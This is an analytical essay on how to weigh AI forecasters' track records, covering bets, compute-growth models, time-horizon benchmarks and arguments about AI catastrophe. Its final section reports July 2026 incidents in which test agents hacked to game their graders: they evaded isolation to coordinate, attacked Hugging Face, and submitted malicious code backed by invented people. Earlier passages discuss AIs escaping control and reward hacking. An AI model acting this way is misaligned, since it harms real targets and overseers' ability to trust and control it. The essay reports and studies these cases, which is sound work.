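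In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would need very little computing power, rewrite its own code and soon transform the world. Ben Garfinkel thinks progress since then fits Hanson's side better, because it has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data.

Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. In a later comment, Garfinkel explained that while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that some dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He wrote down the examples that came to mind, then realised that he couldn't show they were typical. He also conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's estimates, but he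 still thought the examples revealed a bias towards dramatic predictions.

A list like this can show that someone has made a certain kind of mistake, but not how often. The 2001 prediction failed regardless of who cites it, but how far to trust Yudkowsky now depends heavily on whether it was one failure in three or one in thirty.

One critic replied that anybody who makes big claims early will have a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records have said less. The critic thought Yudkowsky's record was a good reason to take his ideas seriously, even if he is often overconfident about them. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but he thought most people in their community already took the danger seriously and now needed to know whether its probability was closer to 5% or 99%.

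I think finding neglected ideas and estimating probabilities are separate uses of a track record. Someone looking for ideas can put up with several bad ones for the sake of one that proves important, but someone who wants a probability has to count the bad ones too.

 

### A gold medal at the Olympiad

One of Yudkowsky's predictions had a stated probability and a deadline, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took the other side. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to reach the gold standard, under contest conditions, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which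 Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They staked only their reputations.

The terms were still open to dispute, because Yudkowsky had talked about AI having the ability by the end of 2025, and the contest takes place in July. On Manifold, some traders in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* thought a new AI could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

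That July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true, and the market resolved as "yes".

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, and Christiano had given it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and someone who had trusted Christiano four times as much should still trust him twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano had calculated in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and that he himself would earn an eighth of a bit if none did. He added that it would be reasonable to change one's mind by less, since neither of them had thought about the question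 for long.

How good Yudkowsky's forecast looks also depends on what it is compared with. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a similar event a 2.3% chance, so the result favours him over them by about 7 to 1. But soon after Christiano's post, a trader reported pushing the Manifold price down from 58% to 40%, and the result favours even the lower price over Yudkowsky's forecast by 2.5 to 1.

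The medal was partly luck. Christiano had noted that an AI would get four attempts and that one year's problems might well suit it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that five of that year's problems were easy or medium by the contest's standards, for only the second time since 2000. The sixth was exceptionally hard, and both AIs failed it. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. Epoch AI concluded that the AIs had shown they were reliable, but not that they could do anything new. The medal alone was weak evidence of AI's mathematical ability, though the proofs of 2026 have since removed any doubt about it.

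Christiano had also warned that the result would provide little evidence about his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, such as whether AI progress will be gradual. They had looked for a question that would test those disagreements but couldn't agree on one.

### Cotra's model and her forecast for 2026

When a forecaster publishes the calculation behind a date, critics can find which part was wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, put the arrival of AGI around the 2050s. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AGI, using reference points from biology such as the human brain. She then estimated how fast the available computing would grow, mainly through higher spending by companies, cheaper chips, and algorithms that got more out of each chip.

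Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later data. She was close on spending and on the price of computing, but she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Mostly for this reason, effective computing (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied.

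A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If effective computing grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow a trillionfold is

years = 12 / log₁₀ *g*

This comes to 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and shortens the time to 13 years, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

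Cotra had taken that input mainly from a single paper on image recognition. In the paper, the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or progress of about 68% a year. She then lowered the figure because she expected slower progress on harder and less well-defined tasks. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Her critics were only partly right about where the problem lay. The blogger nostalgebraist objected mainly that the model depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, and mentioned the weak estimate for algorithms almost as an aside. Luu made the same main objection in his 2022 review. They were right that a long, careful report could depend on one or two guesses, but the guess they attacked has held up fairly well so far. Yudkowsky rejected the approach because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. According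 to Astral Codex Ten, this hasn't happened, although Yudkowsky's view that AGI would come before 2050 now looks right.

With the corrected inputs, a later version of the model gives a date of about 2030. Astral Codex Ten finds this encouraging because it matches what people now expect, but agreement with current opinion doesn't show that the date is right. The growth rates have been tested, but nobody will know whether the biological estimates were good until someone builds an AGI. Still, Cotra published her inputs as well as the date, so her critics could explain why the date looked too late.

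Cotra underestimated the pace again in January 2026. The best AI then had a time horizon of five hours, meaning it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person that long. The trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours because progress had perhaps sped up recently, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

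Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecast was already much too low. METR, where she now worked, had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6. One more doubling in the next ten months would reach her median forecast, and the latest doubling had taken only about two months. Her new guess was over 100 hours. In January she had given that only about a 1% chance, assuming her forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits her three numbers well.

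It may be impossible to say which forecast was closer. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the newest AIs. METR had acknowledged this problem in January in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Cotra doubted that her colleagues could make enough harder tasks to keep measuring through the year.

The revision also makes it unclear which forecast to grade. Someone who grades only her January forecast will probably find her too cautious, but may not if they grade only the March one. Under the day-by-day scoring of IARPA's tournament, the January forecast would count for the first 50 days and the March one for the remaining 300.

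### Loud claims and complete lists

Several websites now keep public records of predictions about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" ones. By September 2026 it had graded five of its eleven predictions, with one hit and four misses. The misses were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists. A list of only the loudest predictions, read on its own, gives the impression that people in AI constantly exaggerate.

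The only hit is Yudkowsky's Olympiad prediction. The site lists it as a claim that an AI would win gold by 2025, but Yudkowsky had given this only a 16% chance, so he presumably thought it was unlikely. The site counts Hinton's 2016 prediction as a miss. He said that within five years AI would do better than radiologists, and that people should stop training new ones. The site graded him on whether demand for radiologists or their numbers fell. The number in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, so his advice was bad, but this doesn't show how well AI could read scans in 2021.

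AI Prophecy Index selects forecasters rather than individual claims. It tracks 56 predictions by Cotra, Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who are all known for taking rapid AI progress seriously. Readers may learn a lot about these three forecasters from the results, but not how sceptics have done.

The same set of forecasts can support opposite verdicts, depending on which ones are counted. Suppose that 100 people each name the year in which AI will reach some milestone, with five people choosing each year from 2023 to 2042, and that AI reaches it in 2029. Thirty people were too early, five were right and 65 were too late, so most people underestimated AI. But the ten who said 2023 or 2024 probably got the most attention, so a list of the ten most prominent forecasts would include only ones that were too early, while a list of the ten most sceptical would include only ones that were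 too late.

The result also depends on the date of the review. By the end of 2025, only the fifteen forecasts for 2023 to 2025 would have come due, and all of them would have failed. A reviewer then would conclude that people overestimate AI, because the forecasts whose dates would prove too late would still be open.

Even a complete list of forecasts can fail to show that forecasters were too cautious if it records each forecast as "AI will do this by a certain year". In the example, everyone who named 2029 or a later year would be counted as correct, including those whose dates were 13 years too late. The AI researchers' median forecast for solving a major open problem in mathematics would now count as correct if it were written as "by 2054".

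## Whether short-term accuracy says anything about long-term claims

Nearly all AI forecasts that anyone can grade so far looked only a few years ahead, while the claims people most want to judge concern the next few decades. A good record on next year's questions helps decide between two long-term views only if the views imply different answers to those questions. The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 suggests that differing long-term views often don't imply different short-term answers.

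The survey asked its volunteers when they expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the people who said 2030 or earlier with those who named a later year. The early group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the later group averaged +0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

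The early group tended to forecast higher benchmark results, but small differences between forecasts are hard to test. Suppose one view predicts a result of 42% and the other 38%, each with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the result is 41%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.03 in favour of the first view. Even if the first view is right, it would typically take about 40 independent results to shift the odds tenfold. The survey had five benchmarks, and scores on them tend to rise together, so the results are not fully independent.

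Two people can also make the same benchmark forecasts and still expect AGI decades apart, because they disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI thinks a crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI. If two such people both give a 90% chance that AI will pass some coding test next year, and it does, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, so the result doesn't favour either person's AGI forecast.

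The equal scores are even weaker evidence about people with Erdil's view, because hardly any of them took part. Nine in ten respondents expected the all-purpose machines by 2040, so most of the "later" group expected them in the 2030s.

### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into the same problem in their 2021 debate about the speed of AI progress. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually, and had predicted in a 2018 essay that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected much less warning, with life going on more or less as usual until the world suddenly started to end. He described Christiano's view as smooth growth that would continue until it ended the world smoothly. He thought that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending the straight lines on existing graphs.

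Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology and let Yudkowsky choose it. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano should write down what he expected over the next five years, so that others could see where they disagreed. They considered the market for machine translation, romantic chatbots and self-driving cars. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to twofold than tenfold. Yudkowsky thought its use might jump, but he didn't predict that it would.

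Christiano suggested a way round this. If Yudkowsky thought surprises were common, he could give several surprising events a 20% chance each, where Christiano gave them 5%. If none of five such events happened, the likelihood ratio would be (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4, in Christiano's favour. This would be a fair test of how often trends break, but a person can believe that trends usually hold and still expect one enormous break when AI starts to improve itself.

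Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one early sign for each view. Very fast economic growth would support Christiano's, and the Olympiad gold medal would support Yudkowsky's. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy now. So the clearest evidence for Christiano's view would arrive only once AI had begun to transform the world.

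Christiano objected that his view of AGI drew on beliefs that also bore on everyday questions, and that if Yudkowsky's did not, only Christiano risked being proved wrong. He was right that a forecaster who takes no risk earns no credit. But if Christiano had won a series of bets by extending trends, his wins would mostly have been evidence for trend extrapolation, which Yudkowsky also used for the near future.

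### Skill on other subjects

A good track record on elections and wars could be a reason to trust a forecaster about the distant future of AI, if the same habits work for both. AI forecasters make it possible to test part of that condition, because they have recently become very good at general questions.

ForecastBench compares AIs with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AIs were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, built by the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters'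 median forecast on the market questions, which often concern one-off events.

The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. That is too high to rule out equal accuracy, but it doesn't prove it. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human side of the comparison was out of date. The superforecasters had last answered ForecastBench's questions in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done against later AIs on other questions, and it admits that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's objection is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in the answer because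 it sells superforecasters' predictions. Dominus (2026) reanalyzed the benchmark in *The Copier Line* and found that the superforecasters' market score depends on only 57 resolved questions.

Good Judgment also asked whether the AIs were forecasting or just copying the market price. ForecastBench gives participants the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all by AIs, with the market. He found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. Submitting the market price unchanged would score about 71 on ForecastBench's index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's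 system. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68 with the price and 51.5 without it, while always answering 50% would score 50.

Metaculus compares its professional forecasters with AIs on the same new questions. In July Good Judgment pointed out that, by Metaculus's own account, the professionals had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". By November Alexander was citing a different contest on the site, the Metaculus Cup, as a sign that AIs now equal or beat the best humans. The quarterly contests use only short-term questions, so their results don't show how well the professionals or the AIs would do on forecasts for 2040.

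Yet the same AIs and top humans have kept underestimating AI, most recently when they gave it a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. General forecasting skill evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI, even a few months ahead. One reason may be that forecasters on general questions can start from a market price that already reflects what many informed people know. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd is already nearly certain of the answers. Crowd estimates for 2050 exist too, but the crowd has no track record on such long-term questions. An AI that relies on the crowd will repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

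### Benchmarks and real work

Someone who forecasts AI benchmarks accurately may be less accurate about other developments in AI. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on AI companies' revenue. The revenue result comes from one question in one year, and everyone who answered it faced the same surprise. Epoch AI also points out that benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks in parallel.

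The writer Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap in November 2026. He used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks, then compared these with OpenAI and Google data on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

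An AI that sometimes finishes a three-day task may still fail one short task in five, so the twelve-minute figure may be accurate even though the same company's agents were doing far longer tasks two months earlier or later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

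OpenAI published figures in November that allow a rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human help in two bands of length. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task gets twice as long:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

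The last two rows of the table come from fitting this formula to the middle of each band.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Fitted 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's, though it lies far outside the bands used to calculate it. The table also shows that growth depends heavily on the success rate. At 80% the time horizon hardly grew, which fits Naam's claim that reality is falling further behind the forecasts. At 50% it grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is almost as fast as on METR's original chart, for which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four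 months. A company that wants to leave AIs unsupervised needs the higher success rate, but a researcher who can quickly check the results may gain a lot from an AI that succeeds half the time. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents, so the figures don't measure ability alone.

In an addendum, Naam lists three objections from critics. The Epoch index may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some real tasks may be impossible. Anthropic's lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because each ratio compares benchmark and workplace results for the same models. Impossible tasks explain part of the gap. If nobody could have completed 15% of the tasks in each band, the fitted 80% horizon for October would rise from 16 to about 33 minutes, which would halve Naam's ratios.

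Errors in the benchmark could explain some of the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the figures for how long the tasks take people could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. With both corrections at their most favourable, the ratio for OpenAI would still be about 7. Naam's exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but there is probably a large gap.

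METR has begun to test messier work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Time horizons kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

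Extending the curve is also problematic. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Someone who forecast the first jump correctly may have had less insight than the graph suggests.

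Even success on real tasks may not mean faster progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to hand AI any work they can specify as a task and keep doing the essential work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that their users are better off. He predicts that even complete automation of tasks in most office jobs won't cause an abrupt change. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is evidence against this view.

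These disagreements are easier to test than predicted dates for AGI. Naam, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* forecasters have reason to expect different numbers for unaided work and research speed over the next year or two. A good record on those questions would be much stronger evidence for their long-term views than another correct benchmark forecast.

### What would happen if

Many long-term claims about AI concern what would follow from a choice, such as building a superintelligence or pausing research. A forecaster with a good record on ordinary questions may do badly on conditional questions like these. Alexander reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AIs were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

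A correct conditional forecast can also mislead the person who asked for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next few years, and governments are 80% likely to pause AI development if it happens and 10% likely to do so otherwise. Suppose also that a pause would halve the chance of a later catastrophe, whether or not the accident happens.

| Chance of catastrophe | With a pause | Without a pause |
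|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 10% | 20% |
| If there is no accident | 2% | 4% |
| Overall | 7.3% | 4.8% |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would say that catastrophe is more likely if governments pause, because two-thirds of pauses follow an accident. A minister who took this as advice would reject a policy that halves the risk. The minister needs a causal forecast of how much the pause itself would change the risk.

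Alexander explains that forecasters can approximate a causal forecast by combining many conditional ones, as the table does for accidents. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for a person to work through, but an AI could do it with little compute. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has yet studied how well it works. A forecaster who left out accidents would get the wrong answer about the pause, however many other factors they included.

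Causal forecasts are hard to grade because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, play on many times and count the outcomes. If a treaty lowers the share of games that end in war from 15% to 10%, a thousand games with the treaty and a thousand without will usually measure the difference to within about three percentage points. The researchers can then see whether a forecaster who predicts outcomes well also predicts the effects of a change.

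Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game such as Freeciv. Alexander replies that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal accuracy may still be similar in both. That is a reasonable hope, but a forecaster can learn Freeciv's rules because they stay the same from one game to the next. Good results in the game would be only mild encouragement to trust AIs' advice on a pause, though bad results would be a strong warning against it.

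### Ten years and more

The most direct evidence would come from old long-range forecasts whose target dates have passed. Luke Muehlhauser looked for some in the 2019 Open Philanthropy review that discusses the 1964 prediction of a central data store. He found it hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to grade, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare them with. His review therefore leaves open how good people are at long-range forecasting.

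Tetlock's results are more discouraging. In his original study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance by about five years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues graded forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

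This is some evidence that short-term skill carries over to the long term when it reflects real knowledge of a subject. It also mildly favors AI experts over superforecasters, since the experts did better on AI in the 2022 tournament. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and very few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1988, so much of the result depends on a handful of cases. AI changes fast, and the two groups' forecasts of it have since become much more alike.

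How quickly accuracy fades also depends on whether the errors all go in the same direction. Suppose that AI improves each year by a factor 1.2 times as large as a forecaster expects. After one year the forecast is off by a factor of 1.2, which most people would call a good result. If the forecaster makes the same mistake every year, the forecast will be off by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, after ten years. If yearly errors of that size went randomly in either direction, they would partly cancel, and the typical error after ten years would be a factor of about 1.8.

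It takes a series of years, rather than one good year, to show which kind of error a forecaster makes. Since 2022, panels' forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly erred in the same direction, by being too late, and this kind of error grows fastest. Anyone who uses their forecasts for the 2030s should probably move the dates earlier, at least for tasks like those on the benchmarks. It is much less clear how far to move the dates for AI taking over whole jobs, because panels have had few results on that to learn from.

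## What can be learned about a catastrophe before it happens

Forecasters could correct a biased estimate of AI progress after a few more years of results, but nobody could check a forecast of a disaster that leaves no survivors against the outcome. Scenarios partly make up for the missing tests. People can also learn something beforehand from a smaller, safer event if it resembles the disaster closely enough.

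In an online discussion of superintelligence, one participant wanted to judge the danger by Popper's standard of falsifiability. Another asked how a follower of Popper would assess the claim that a nuclear war would be a disaster. The first replied that people can explode one bomb in a desert, measure the effects and infer, a bit less convincingly, what many bombs would do to cities. The same participant saw no equivalent test for superintelligence, because anyone who built one to test it would find out too late that it was dangerous.

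A nuclear test in the desert is informative because heat and blast follow the same physics over sand as over a city, and people already know what fire does to houses. It reveals much less about effects that only many bombs would have, such as smoke from burning cities cooling the climate, which scientists have to estimate with models. So even claims about nuclear war depend on tests, background knowledge and theory. For AI, researchers can test weaker systems, test dangerous abilities one at a time, or study an imaginary AI in a mathematical model.

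### Models that leave out the danger

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine what a theoretical model of these risks would need. They point out that nobody should run an experiment to see whether AI would wipe out humanity unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Even indirect experiments usually involve building powerful AI, whereas a theoretical model is safe.

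"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" discusses how to evaluate the hypothesis that almost any goal people could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. The paper calls this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and takes no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis leaves open how powerful the AI would have to be and whether anyone could build it, so even someone who thinks AI is fairly safe could accept it.

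They explain their method with a dispute about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. Predicting the actual flight might take calculus, which neither of them knows, but they can check Bob's objection with a cruder model, as long as the Moon moves in it and the journey takes time. The Moon travels about one kilometre a second, so in three days it moves about 260,000 km, or 75 times its own diameter. Bob's objection is sound, although this sum ignores gravity. A model with a stationary Moon would predict a perfect landing, but it couldn't settle the dispute because it leaves out the Moon's motion.

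Kovarik and colleagues then apply the method to a common argument for their hypothesis. According to this argument, people can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take its surroundings apart, since almost anything can serve as a resource. People depend on those surroundings, so they die if the AI goes far enough. A sufficiently powerful AI will also get around any restrictions. Each step implies a condition that a useful model must meet, and Kovarik and colleagues add a general condition about accuracy.

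| Condition | Example that fails it |
|---|---|
| The things people care about are not simple labels | A game in which the AI's two actions are "help" and "harm" |
| The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre full of objects that nobody can change |
| Humanity can die out | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| The AI has some way round restrictions, such as using other people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or surprising its designers | A model of the Earth inside the game *Minecraft* |
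| Its makers tried to represent the real situation | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |

The real world meets all these conditions, but nobody can solve it. A rigorous proof would also require experts to find the AI's best strategy for a given goal and show that no other strategy does much better. They can do this for simple decision problems and some variants of poker, but every condition in the table makes it harder. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that a model that met them all would be too complex to solve. They conclude that if experiments are also too dangerous, extinction by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

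I think that conclusion goes a little too far. Kovarik and colleagues haven't proved that no solvable model could meet the conditions, and scientists learn a great deal about systems they can't solve. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, but anyone can learn from experience that careless moves lose to Stockfish. The paper's authors also allow that researchers could run experiments on an unsolvable model, or split the question into smaller ones. Their conditions are most useful for rejecting bad evidence. If a simulated AI never hurts anybody but has no way round its restrictions, that shouldn't reassure us any more than Alice's landing on a stationary Moon.

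### One try or many

Experiments on real AIs don't require solving a model, but the results may not apply to stronger AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important results won't. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone, when people can still change its goals, from the time after, when it would succeed if it tried. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap" between these periods, they write, but must work after it on the first try. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare this to expecting a spacecraft tested only on Earth to survive near Mars.

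Barnett and colleagues reply that cars, planes and electricity became safe because engineers built one version after another and fixed the faults they found. They expect AIs to pass through a wide range of intermediate power in which people can do the same. Microsoft already has intermediate power of this kind, since nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't take over the world. Similarly, if people engineered their descendants to be cleverer over many generations, they could correct mistakes long before the cleverest could overpower everyone else. (Those descendants would presumably keep human drives, and the two sides dispute whether AIs would have them.) OpenAI made its models more controllable by releasing them and patching the problems it noticed, without first finding a general solution to alignment.

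Kraus also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown why there should be a clean break. He suggests they may be assuming a sudden jump in ability, like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and he considers such a jump far from certain. Without one, he thinks developers could keep making progress step by step.

The claim that we get only one try would be much stronger if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, but it doesn't depend entirely on a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to enslaved young dragons and argue that, however slowly the dragons grow up, they will eventually turn on their masters. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether their speed of growth matters. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it misses the point that slow growth helps only if the young dragons' behaviour reveals what the adults will do.

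Having enough rounds of testing is a separate issue from being able to see every fault. Suppose a kind of AI has 20 serious faults, and each round of testing and repair removes half of the faults that testers can see. If they can see all of them but have time for only two rounds, five faults remain. After ten rounds, there is only about a 2% chance that any remain. But if one of the 20 appears only in an AI strong enough to win, no number of earlier rounds will remove it. Barnett and colleagues' argument about intermediate power is a good reason to expect more rounds, but a weaker reason to expect that testers will see every fatal fault in time.

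Repeated correction can also teach an AI the wrong goal. Kovarik and colleagues point out that continual training on human feedback amounts to maximising people's approval over the long term, which is an imperfect goal.

If Barnett and colleagues are right, faults should appear while people can still stop the AI, and repairs should mostly hold in later, stronger models, even in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if old faults kept coming back in more dangerous forms, or if researchers caught an AI behaving well only until it had a chance to escape control. Anyone could observe these outcomes without a catastrophe, but no number of successful repairs to weak AIs could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about the first AI strong enough to win.

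### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real targets in two tests of their hacking skills. In one, run by OpenAI, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been unable to solve their tasks because of mistakes in the setup, and were looking for ways to fool the program that graded them. They realised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but took part anyway.

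The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's model Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought several cases had come close to causing harm. The attack on Hugging Face didn't cause major damage either, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

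These agents fit Barnett and colleagues' description of intermediate power. They could do things their operators had not anticipated, but they couldn't get away with them for long. Barnett and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems. One of their examples was reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to get a good score. The Hugging Face attack was reward hacking on a huge scale. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that their view allowed for such an incident and that repairs should follow.

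People who expect a catastrophe could also say that the incident fitted their view. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that, according to *AI 2027*, training AIs to complete tasks would give them goals based on success, which they would pursue in ways nobody intended. Before investigators had published their findings, the essay asked whether such an AI would manipulate people if that were the easiest route, and whether it would cover its tracks. By the end of August, investigators had reported examples of both. The essay deserves only modest credit, however, because it raised these possibilities as questions and gave no probabilities.

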